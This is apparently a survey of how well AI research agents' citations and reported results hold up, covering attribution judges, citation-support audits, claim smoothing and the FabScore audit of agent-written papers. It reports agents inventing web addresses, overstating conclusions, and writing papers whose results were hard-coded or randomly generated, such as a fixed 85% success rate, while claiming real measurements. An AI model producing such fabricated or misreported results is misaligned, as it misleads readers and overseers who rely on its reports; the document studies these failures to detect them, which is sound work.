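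Checking a claim against a longer document is still an unsolved problem. *GauntletScore* (November 2026), which matches the best published checkers, averaged 79.5% on LLM-AggreFact, only about four points more than GPT-4 scored in 2024 on a slightly smaller version of the collection. Its results ranged from 91% on one dataset to 60% on ExpertQA, which consists of answers to questions from specialists. GPT-4 and MiniCheck had both scored 59% on ExpertQA two years earlier.

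Judges have probably improved at least somewhat on expert questions in that time, so the labels may be part of the problem. A judge loses points when it assesses a mislabelled item correctly. Seo and colleagues re-examined 100 ExpertQA items, half of them labelled as unsupported. They found 14 of the 100 too ambiguous to use, and after their corrections only 29 unsupported items remained.

Strong new models also make mistakes that are harder to attribute to labeling errors. In *Beyond fabrication*, Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether numbers in agent-written papers were traceable to their stated source. It accepted 19 of the 53 numbers that human annotators had marked as untraceable, and all 19 were attributed to the wrong source. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) similarly found that checking whether a legal authority supports a claim remains difficult even when the judge already has the right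 authority.

### Why judges make mistakes

**Ambiguous labels.** Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks and used four language models to flag possible errors for annotators to check. The annotators found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and 159 ambiguous items (9.1%). In one ambiguous item, a judge had to know that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items moved MiniCheck from second to fifth among nine models. These percentages do not apply to the original benchmarks, because the researchers had already filtered out many unclear statements and did not check every remaining item by hand.

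A judge can't find support in text it never receives. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that keeping only a fixed opening portion of each source inflates the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold. Evaluators may be tempted to cut sources anyway because long inputs cost more. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, cut sources to 5,000 characters for their relevance check, though they don't mention a cut for the factual check. Missing text also affects comparisons between judges and human labels. Li and colleagues traced 26.8% of 321 GPT-3.5 errors to a mismatch in information, often because the annotators had seen a whole web page and the model only an extract.

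**Claims that need several passages.** The original MiniCheck compares a claim with one document at a time and accepts it if any document supports it. If one paper gives a drug's dose and another gives its effect, MiniCheck rejects a claim that combines them. Joining the documents would put both facts in the same text, but the judge would still have to connect them. On CoverBench, a dataset of complex claims about material such as financial tables, the larger MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1. Seo and colleagues trained another small model with and without extra examples that required several steps. The examples raised its CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0, so training can close part of the gap with o1.

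**Numbers and qualifiers.** Two thirds of the errors that Li and colleagues studied came from overlooking or misreading details such as dates, names and quantities, or from failing to draw a simple inference. Newer judges do better. Leung and colleagues planted errors in a report, and their eight judges rejected almost all claims that asserted the opposite of the truth and about 86% of the subtlest errors, which included understated figures and mixtures of true and false details. Some cases have no clear answer. If a source gives 1000.3 and the report gives 1000, the verdict depends on how much precision the claim needs.

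Judges sometimes accept a claim that goes beyond what the source says. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the evidence describes a man who seems to have been a party leader and fell out of favour with the regime. GPT-3.5 accepted the claim that he was a traitor, although people fall out of favour for many reasons. Judges also make the opposite mistake and reject a claim because the source does not state it outright. Li and colleagues tried stricter and more detailed instructions, but these mostly reduced one kind of mistake while increasing the other.

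Even judges with similar scores differ in their balance between rejecting supported claims and accepting unsupported ones. In the test by Leung and colleagues, judges rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that the cited page did support. The researchers conclude that excessive strictness is the main problem, but this is not true of every judge. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate of wrongful rejection, yet its F1 of 0.67 implies that more than 40% of the claims it accepted were unsupported. The test used only one report, full of deliberate errors, in which 18.4% of the citations supported their claims.

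### Human agreement as the ceiling

If two careful people disagree about a claim, no judge can match both. Researchers often report human agreement as Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. When most claims are supported, raw agreement can be high because annotators would often agree by chance. Suppose two annotators each mark 90% of claims as supported and agree on 90% of all claims. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so κ is only 0.44.

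How closely a judge can match human labels is limited by how well the annotators agree with each other, which varies by task. In *Beyond fabrication*, the two annotators reached a κ of 0.96 on whether a number was traceable, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.64 against their labels, so the judge has a lot of room to improve on that task. In CLAIM-BENCH, the annotators' κ was 0.66 for marking claims but only 0.30 for marking evidence. A low score for finding evidence may therefore reflect the vagueness of the task as much as the weakness of the models.

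Agreement also falls when the verdicts become finer. *GANDR* (2026), an audit tool for legal answers, sorts claims into four classes, three of which mean that something is wrong. Measured against two law-trained annotators, its flags had a precision of 80% and a recall of 87.5%, but κ for the exact class was only 0.275. The tool can point a lawyer to suspicious claims, but it doesn't reliably identify what is wrong with them. Recall would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the sample contained equal numbers from each of the tool's classes. Three quarters of the claims were therefore ones the tool had flagged, which left few chances to find errors it had missed.

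A judge that appears to match human agreement may not be as good as a human. Studies often pool several people's ratings into one label and compare the judge with that label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that where the raters disagreed, this often made the judge appear to equal or beat them. The paper examined only judges of code summaries and of the short notes programmers attach to their changes, but attribution studies pool labels too.

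### Why most alarms can be false

Take 1,000 claims again, 10% of them unsupported, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both kinds. It flags 80 of the unsupported claims, but also 180 of the supported ones, so only 80 of its 260 alarms are correct, or 31%. In general, if *r* is the share of unsupported claims, *h* the judge's recall on them and *f* its false-positive rate:

Share of correct alarms = *rh* / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

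A judge that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of claim does much better, but a third of its alarms are still false. The table also includes two real judges, with the error rates that Goo and colleagues measured on SciFact. AttrScore-3B is a small trained verifier.

| Judge | Unsupported claims flagged (of 100) | Supported claims flagged (of 900) | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 80 | 180 | 31% |
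| Right 95% of the time | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| AttrScore-3B | 54 | 90 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 486 | 16% |

AttrScore-3B misses almost half of the unsupported claims, and GPT-4o raises so many false alarms that the unsupported claims it finds are hard to pick out. If half of the claims were unsupported, roughly the rate Onweller and colleagues found for the citations of several research agents, 80% of the claims AttrScore-3B flags would be flagged correctly.

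False alarms also distort the overall result. The first judge flags 26% of the claims in a report where only 10% are unsupported. An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this:

True rate = (flagged rate − *f*) / (*h* − *f*) = (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 10%

The correction works only if the error rates hold for the reports under audit, and they may not.

### One set of reports, several error rates

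Goo and colleagues ran five judges on the same outputs from four open models, with and without research-agent software around them. The most lenient judge marked about 3% of the simplest system's citations as unsupported, while the strictest marked 14% to 18%, depending on the system. The judges also disagreed about which citations were unsupported. In a sample of 300 cited sentences, when one judge flagged a citation, another judge accepted it 60% to 80% of the time.

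Goo and colleagues attribute much of the difference to false alarms, because the strictest judge had rejected 75% of the supported claims in SciFact. But at that rate it would have flagged most of the agents' citations, and it flagged fewer than a fifth. Its false-alarm rate must have been far lower on the agents' reports, so an auditor can't simply use a benchmark's error rates in the correction above.

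One proposal is to set the judge's threshold using examples that people have labelled. To catch at least 90% of unsupported citations, an auditor could, for example, collect 99 citations known to be unsupported, sort them by the judge's support score from lowest to highest, and use the 90th score as the threshold. The judge then flags every citation that scores at or below it. This method, called split conformal calibration, guarantees the catch rate on average, provided that new unsupported citations resemble the collected ones.

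The guarantee failed when Goo and colleagues calibrated on easy cases, in which the cited passage came from elsewhere in the same paper and did not answer the question. A threshold meant to catch 90% of unsupported citations caught only 37% of the harder cases in SciFact, where the passage is on topic but does not support the claim. Calibrating on harder examples restores the guarantee but sends human reviewers more citations that are in fact supported.

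Comparisons between agents can be more reliable than the support rates a judge reports. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) used a small entailment model to test whether an agent cites more faithfully when it sees more of each source. Moving the judge's threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 changed the support rates, but the agent did better with more of each source at every threshold. The improvement also held with a second judge from a different model family.

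## How often do research agents' citations support their claims?

An auditor can check, in order, whether a cited source exists, whether it is about the topic of the claim, and whether it supports the claim. Recent agents' citations usually pass the first two checks. Published pass rates for the third range from below 40% to above 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers count.

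### Does the source exist?

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller et al., May 2026) tested the web links in reports by 14 models. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of the links worked. A link may fail because the page has disappeared or because the model invented the address.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, told the two cases apart with the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They took reports that ten systems from 2025 had written for *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 research tasks devised by domain experts. If an address did not open, they looked for an archived copy from any date, and they counted the address as invented if there was none. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the addresses did not open, and 3.0% to 13.3% counted as invented.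 Five of the ten systems show the range:

| System | Addresses | Did not open | Counted as invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler models with search. The gap is mostly due to Gemini's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the deep research addresses. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight simpler models.

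Rao and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, partly because they exclude pages that block automated access. But the archive is incomplete, and they count a real page as invented if it was never saved there, so the figures could be too high or too low.

Agents can fix most dead links themselves if they have a link checker. In a second experiment, three models could use one to correct their citations before giving a final answer. The share of addresses that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, but most of those sampled were live or merely blocked. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, also used the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had flagged.

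Published papers contain far fewer invented references. In 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers. CIDRAP, a US infectious-disease research centre, says in its news report *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) that the team verified 97.1 million references and found 4,046, or about one in 24,000, that matched no existing publication.

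The true number of fabricated references is probably higher. According to Practical Neurology, the audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, and an invented reference may well have none. Topaz's team also estimated that 91% of its flags were correct, but did not estimate how many fabrications it missed. The comparison with agents is also rough because the audit searched for titles, whereas an agent that gets one character of a real web address wrong may be counted as having invented it.

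This baseline is not purely human, either. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The sharpest rise, in mid-2024, coincided with the spread of AI writing tools. The audit could not establish the cause, but the 2023 rate is the safer estimate of how often people fabricate references without AI.

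### On the topic, but often without support

Onweller and colleagues also ran the other two tests. They drew 130 research questions from *DeepResearch Bench* and BrowseComp, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, and had each model search the web and write a cited report. A program then split the report into sentences and paired each sentence with its links. For each pair, one judge decided whether the linked page was on the sentence's topic, and another decided whether the page supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates.

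| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
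| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

All 11 closed models scored above 80% for citing on-topic pages, but their support rates ranged from 39% to 77%. Someone who checks a few links in a GPT-5.4 report would nearly always find a working page about the right subject, though by this count more than half of those pages would not support the sentence that cites them.

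Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than 20 points below Opus 4.5. Onweller and colleagues suspect that citing more sources makes a model more likely to mix them up. GPT-5 Mini fits that idea, since it produced the most citations and had the lowest support rate among the closed models. But this evidence comes from comparing models that also differ in many other ways.

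The results may also rest on fewer than 130 questions. The paper gives the share of questions for which each model produced a report with valid citations. Values such as 83.3%, 96.7% and 16.7% are possible with 30 questions per model but not with 130. If each model was given 30 questions, Pixtral Large's support rate comes from only five reports.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. At every limit, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of cited pages were on topic, but the share of claims that the cited pages supported fell as the limit rose.

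| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: supported | Claude Opus 4.6: supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's support rate fell by 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 22. The paper gives the average drop as "approximately 42%", but that figure is in percentage points. In relative terms, GPT-5.4's rate fell by 79% and Claude's by 28%.

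The starting values are uncertain because they may be based on few citations. Onweller and colleagues don't report how many they scored at each depth, but 78.6% could be 11 out of 14, and 80.0% could be 4 out of 5. With 11 out of 14, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 92%. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline comes between 2 and 10 calls, so the size of its decline depends heavily on the starting value. The declines from 10 calls onwards, from 46% to 17% and from 74% to 58%, are probably more reliable.

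Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which the model still finds relevant pages but loses track of which information came from which page. The decline could also occur because an agent with two tool calls writes a short report full of simple facts, while one with 150 calls makes claims that are harder to support. The experiment did not hold the claims constant, so its results can't separate these explanations. The share of citations that are supported can also fall while the number of supported citations rises.

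### How the counting rule changes the rate

When a link comes at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues apply it to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage, because models often use one reference for several related claims. Suppose a paragraph has four sentences and a single link after the last one, and the linked page supports only the first and last sentences. Under this rule, two of the four sentence-link pairs are supported, so the score is 50%. If the link applied only to the last sentence, the score would be 100%, and the paragraph's defect would be that two sentences have no source.

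Other scoring choices also lower the rate. The judge compares each sentence with one source at a time, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail against both. Facts that the judge can't find or is unsure about count as failures, just as contradicted facts do.

The judge may also have been given too little of each page. The 5,000-character limit on the topic test, roughly 800 words, is usually enough to tell what a page is about. If the support test had the same limit, some of the "absent" facts may have been further down the page. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but published no rate of agreement.

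Two benchmarks from 2025 measured this differently and got different results. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du and colleagues had a judge extract only the statements that came with a link, merge duplicates, and compare each remaining statement with the text of the linked page. On this measure, which they call citation accuracy, four commercial deep research agents scored between 78% and 90%, and models with ordinary search scored between 39% and 94%. The measure ignores every sentence without a link.

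*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) split the whole answer into statements and checked each one against every source the system listed. It measured both citation accuracy and the share of relevant statements that no listed source supported. In the four-sentence example, citation accuracy would be 100% and the share of unsupported statements 50%.

| | Onweller and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues |
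|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 130 research queries | 100 expert-written tasks | 168 debate and 135 expert questions |
| Sentence without a link | Takes the next link in the passage | Ignored | Ignored for citation accuracy, but checked against all listed sources |
| Citations that support their claim | 39–77% (closed models) | 78–90% (deep research agents) | 50–79% (deep research agents) |

The counting rule probably explains much of the gap between the first two columns. Some of the questions are the same, and Onweller and colleagues tested newer models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 94% in 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52% in 2026, but the newer model is unlikely to be that much worse.

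The two 2025 studies are harder to reconcile, because they disagree about some products and not others.

| Deep research agent | Citation accuracy, Du and colleagues | Citation accuracy, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Unsupported statements, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 58.0% | 97.5% |

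The products changed between the spring and August of 2025, and the questions differed too. More than half of the questions in *DeepTRACE* are loaded, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also excluded the roughly 15% of sources they could not open, which should have raised their scores, if anything.

The judges also differed in how closely they agreed with people. On 100 pairs, the judge used by Du and colleagues agreed with people on 96% of the supported claims and 92% of the unsupported ones. The *DeepTRACE* judge's verdicts on 100 pairs had a correlation of only 0.62 with human verdicts.

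Some of the *DeepTRACE* figures are also hard to reconcile. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text, and the abstract's range of 40–80% seems to use the lower number. The average Perplexity report had about 30 statements and 6 citations, and 58% of the citations were accurate, so three or four led to a source that supported the statement. But only about seven of the statements were relevant to the question, and if 97.5% of those were unsupported, only one relevant statement in every six reports had support. For both percentages to be right, nearly all of the accurate citations would have to belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant, such as introductions. The figures from Du and colleagues are better tested for the narrower question of whether a link supports the statement next to it.

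*DeepTRACE* also measured how often answers to debate questions were one-sided, which no score for individual citations can detect because every citation in a one-sided answer could be accurate. An answer counted as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against the position. Between 55% and 95% of the deep research agents' answers were one-sided, and OpenAI's agent gave one-sided answers to the same debate whether the question was framed for or against the position.

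### Conclusions stronger than their sources

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested models from late 2026 for a related failure, which they call smoothing. A report smooths when its main conclusions are stronger or broader than the cited documents, taken together, can justify. For example, one report concluded that a training method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of uneven data across institutions, but the cited documents showed that the method reduces the problem without removing it.

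For each conclusion, one model searches all the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searches for anything that limits or contradicts it. The method groups the findings by topic, so that evidence on the same point stands side by side. A judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where 3 or more means that the conclusion is materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, the shares at 3 or above were:

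| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 46–60% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 59–69% |
| QUEST (open) | 55–73% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

These shares may be too high. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions, and one of them agreed on only 62% of those the judge had scored 3 or higher. The judge's score was within one point of that person's 93% of the time, so most of the disagreement was about borderline cases. The differences between systems are large enough to remain even with considerable scoring error of this kind.

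The wording of the question seems to matter. When a user asks which of two approaches looks more promising, the agent has to pick one and tends to drop the qualifications that would weaken its choice. In other cases, an agent combined separate findings into an untested claim. One report described three techniques that each make a model run more efficiently and concluded that using all three would keep a very large model fast, but no cited document had evaluated them together.

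Singha Roy and colleagues examined the logs for one set of questions and found that Luna had opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which are unlikely to include caveats from further down the page.

The researchers then had both models write new reports with the full text of the documents they had cited, with instructions to match their conclusions to the evidence, or with both. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

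| | Original | Instructions only | Full text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 29% | 26% | 23% | 12% |
| Sonnet 5 | 61% | 44% | 51% | 25% |

These results complicate the information-overload explanation for the decline with search depth, because the models overstated less when they had far more text to process. Chaganti's small agent also cited more faithfully when it saw more of each source. Agents may do worse with more sources but better with more text from each one, although the studies measure different things.

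### Which component introduced the error?

Many deep research agents consist of several agents that pass text from one to the next. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces citation errors through three open systems of this kind, on 20 tasks from *DeepResearch Bench*.

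The researchers first measured citation recall, counting only sentences that need a citation. It was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. For each failed sentence, they compared the orchestrator's output with the text it had received, looking for four kinds of error: writing something the input does not support, relying on input that had no citation, leaving out the citation, or giving only some of the citations needed. If the orchestrator had made none of these errors, they checked the component that had supplied its text, and kept working backwards until they found an error or reached the original page.

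| AI-Q component | Its own sentences with an error | Share of errors in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The orchestrator made the fewest errors of the three components but received most of the blame, partly because the method works backwards and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher garbled a fact and the orchestrator then dropped the citation for it, only the orchestrator's error counts. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors for which the orchestrator was the last component to go wrong, and fixing the orchestrator would not necessarily remove them all.

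The type of error also varied. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were statements that the component's input did not support, and the rest were faulty citations. MS-Agent sometimes cited the internal number of a note instead of the web page behind it, which explains some of its low score. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were unsupported statements, often precise statistics that the cited source did not contain. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a general measure of quality.

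Hirsch and colleagues tested two simple fixes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One gave the orchestrator verbatim snippets instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall by about 5 points, from 64.5% to just under 70%, though with standard errors of 3 to 4 points, some of that gain could be due to chance. The share of correct citations rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the snippets and 91.0% with the instruction. AI-Q can therefore look fairly reliable or rather poor, depending on whether an auditor checks the citations it gives or the sentences that need one.

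Someone monitoring only the agent's actions would have seen each component search, summarise and write as intended. Finding these errors required the text passed between components and a judge to compare each component's input with its output. The judge agreed with the human verdict on 76% of 50 sentences, so the breakdown by component is approximate.

### How often do human authors misquote their sources?

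Researchers have checked citations in medical journals since the 1980s by reading the cited work and comparing it with the claim. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 such studies covering about 32,000 quotations, which here include any claim credited to a source. They found errors in 16.9% of quotations and major errors in 8.0%. An error was major if the source did not support the claim at all or the claim seriously misrepresented it. One minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate had not improved over time.

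Older estimates are higher. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reported a total error rate of 25.4% and a major error rate of 11.9%. The difference comes mainly from how the rates were calculated, not from improved accuracy. Authors often cite the same reference more than once, so dividing the number of errors by the number of references gives a higher rate than dividing by the number of quotations. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) had already reported a lower rate by counting quotations. When Baethge and Jergas applied their new method to the 28 studies in their 2015 review, the total error rate fell to 17.0%.

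By these figures, about 83% of human citations are fully accurate, and about 92% are free of major errors. The fairest comparison is with Du and colleagues, who also scored only claims with a source. The deep research agents they tested reached 78% to 90%, roughly the human level, although the human studies counted as errors small slips and second-hand references that a judge might let pass. The agents in *Cited but Not Verified* look much worse than people, at 39% to 77%, but its scoring rule would also penalize a human author who puts one reference at the end of a paragraph.

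## Do the numbers and methods in agent-written papers match the code and logs?

The numbers and methods in agent-written papers often don't match the code and logs. In one audit of 6,978 claims from AI-written papers, half matched the code and logs, about a fifth contradicted them, and the auditor could not settle the rest. Most of the contradictions were about what the experiment did, and far fewer were cases where the experiment was sound but the paper misreported its result.

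### How FabScore checks a paper

In *FabScore* (2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues gave this job to a coding agent, a language model that can read files and run commands. The agent first extracts the paper's claims by listing every number in the tables, every figure, and any number in the results section that isn't in the tables. It skips settings such as the batch size. It also skips statements without a number, so it would not list The AI Scientist's claim to have developed an energy-efficient algorithm.

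The agent then does static analysis, reading the paper and the code without running anything. It looks for contradictions, such as a script that trains a different model from the one in the paper. Some claims need no further work after this step, because the code plainly contradicts them or a saved log confirms them. For a figure, the agent has to find the underlying data, because a saved image is not enough.

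The agent then runs the code for the claims that are still open. If a file is missing, the agent first tries to regenerate it with the project's own scripts. It is not allowed to edit the source code. Finally, each claim gets one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Data fabrication | The code uses different input data from the paper | Fabricated |
| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure | Fabricated |
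| Result fabrication | Data and procedure match, but the reported result does not | Fabricated |
| No code files | No relevant code or output exists | Unverifiable |
| Insufficient evidence | Some relevant material exists, but too little to decide | Unverifiable |
| Verified | The code, a log or a new run supports the claim | Verified |

If a claim has several faults, the verdict is based on the one that comes earliest in the experiment, in the order data, procedure, result. One conference submission claimed that its method improved F1 by 15–30% on real datasets. The repository contained no such experiment, and the scores were typed into the code beside a comment about creating synthetic data. Typed-in scores usually count as experiment fabrication, but here the data were wrong too, so the verdict was data fabrication.

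### Results from 144 papers

Chen and colleagues ran FabScore on 144 papers that came with code. Three research agents wrote 90 of them: the AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS, a multi-agent system from 2026. The other 54 were submissions to the 2025 Agents4Science conference, where AI was the primary author and people could help. The column "Fabricated, if settled" leaves out unverifiable claims.

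| Source | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Fabricated, if settled | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 14% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 55% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 37% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 64% | 81.5% |
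| FARS | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| All | 6,978 | 50.0% | 28.8% | 21.2% | 30% | 48% |

The rates vary so much between sources that the 21.2% average doesn't represent any of them. The average also depends on how many numbers each paper reports, since an accepted conference submission contributed about 90 claims and an MLR-Agent paper about 18. Chen and colleagues say MLR-Agent has the highest rate, but their chart shows a slightly higher rate for the rejected submissions.

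The fabrication rate is 11.7% of claims in the accepted submissions and 53.6% in the rejected ones, but much of that gap comes from claims that FabScore could not check. Among the claims it could check, the rates are 37% for accepted submissions and 64% for rejected ones.

FARS did best by a wide margin. Chen and colleagues suggest that its newer models and more elaborate design explain this. FARS also checks the numbers in its drafts against its result files. FabScore found fabrications in 3 of 30 FARS papers. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, gave volunteer reviewers the code, logs and raw outputs, and the reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 of 140 papers (27.9%). The two figures don't really conflict, because the reviewers also looked for problems such as invented citations, false claims of novelty and badly designed experiments. At least 31 of the 39 papers had a flag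 from only one reviewer.

Of the 1,479 fabricated claims, 1,174 involved experiment fabrication. In 44.6% of those cases, a simulated or hard-coded value replaced part of the experiment. Another 24.0% involved wrongly implemented formulas or metrics, and 18.8% involved steps that ran differently from the paper's description. Many of these cases are bugs, and they count as fabrication only because the term doesn't imply intent. In 64.6% of data fabrication cases, synthetic data replaced the real data that the paper described.

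Result fabrication was the most avoidable type. In 85.9% of these cases, the reported value contradicted an existing log or result file. One FARS paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but its results file recorded 2.2. The percentages for causes are less certain than the verdicts because a language model both proposed the list of causes and sorted the claims into it.

### A success rate written into the code

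One Agents4Science submission reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% for its method, BiCA. FabScore extracted this number from a table as a single claim. The paper defined the success rate as the share of episodes (separate attempts at a task) that reached the goal within a limited number of steps. An auditor would therefore expect code that runs the episodes, counts the successes and divides by the total number of episodes.

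The evaluation script set a base success rate of 0.85 and used a random number generator to produce values around it. The reported rate therefore did not depend on whether any episode succeeded, and the ± 4.5% came from artificial noise. FabScore classified this as experiment fabrication because the code did not carry out the measurement described in the paper.

Rerunning the script would probably have given a figure close to 85%, so an auditor who checked only whether the number reproduced could have accepted it. To catch the problem, an overseer watching the agent's actions would have had to check the script against the paper's definition of success, which is itself a claim audit.

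### Is 21.2% a floor?

Six people with experience in AI research checked FabScore's detections in 30 of the papers. Two of them judged each detection separately and then agreed on a verdict. Chen and colleagues ran this check on two versions of the auditor, one built on Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6) and one on Codex (with GPT-5.4).

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications detected | 144 | 337 |
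| Confirmed by the experts | 142 | 270 |
| Precision | 98.6% | 80.1% |
| Confirmed, with the right type | 119 | 249 |

Claude Code's precision of 98.6% may be slightly too high, because the experts saw the agent's verdict and explanation while judging. The 144 detections are also not independent, since one hard-coded metric can fill a whole table column.

The auditor's recall is unknown because the experts examined only what it had flagged, not the claims FabScore had marked as verified. Finding every fabrication in a paper by hand would take too long.

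The Codex results suggest that the full audit missed some fabrications. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for that audit, which produced the 21.2% figure, because it raised fewer false alarms than Codex, but it also had far fewer confirmed detections. If both had worked from the same list of claims, Claude Code would have missed at least 128 fabrications in the 30 papers, and its recall would be at most 53% (142 out of 270).

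But the auditors may not have checked the same list of claims. The *FabScore* code page shows that the chosen agent also extracts the claims, so each auditor drew up its own list, and the published comparison doesn't give the total number of claims in each. Codex may have divided the same results into more claims, so the 53% doesn't measure recall. Different lists probably don't explain the whole gap, though, because the instructions count each number in a table as one claim, which leaves little room for variation there.

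The headline rate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, by an unknown amount. A second auditor can detect more, and *VeriLoop* (2026) builds an audit by a different model into the research process. But the extra detections need checking. In 58 of the 67 Codex detections that the experts rejected, there was too little evidence to decide either way, and Codex had treated the missing evidence as proof of fabrication.

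### What AI reviewers missed

The Agents4Science submissions also had AI reviews, which Chen and colleagues compared with FabScore's findings. Of the 1,027 fabricated claims FabScore detected in 38 submissions, the AI reviews raised a concern about 142 (13.8%). This share was highest for data fabrication (51.9%) and lowest for experiment fabrication (10.2%).

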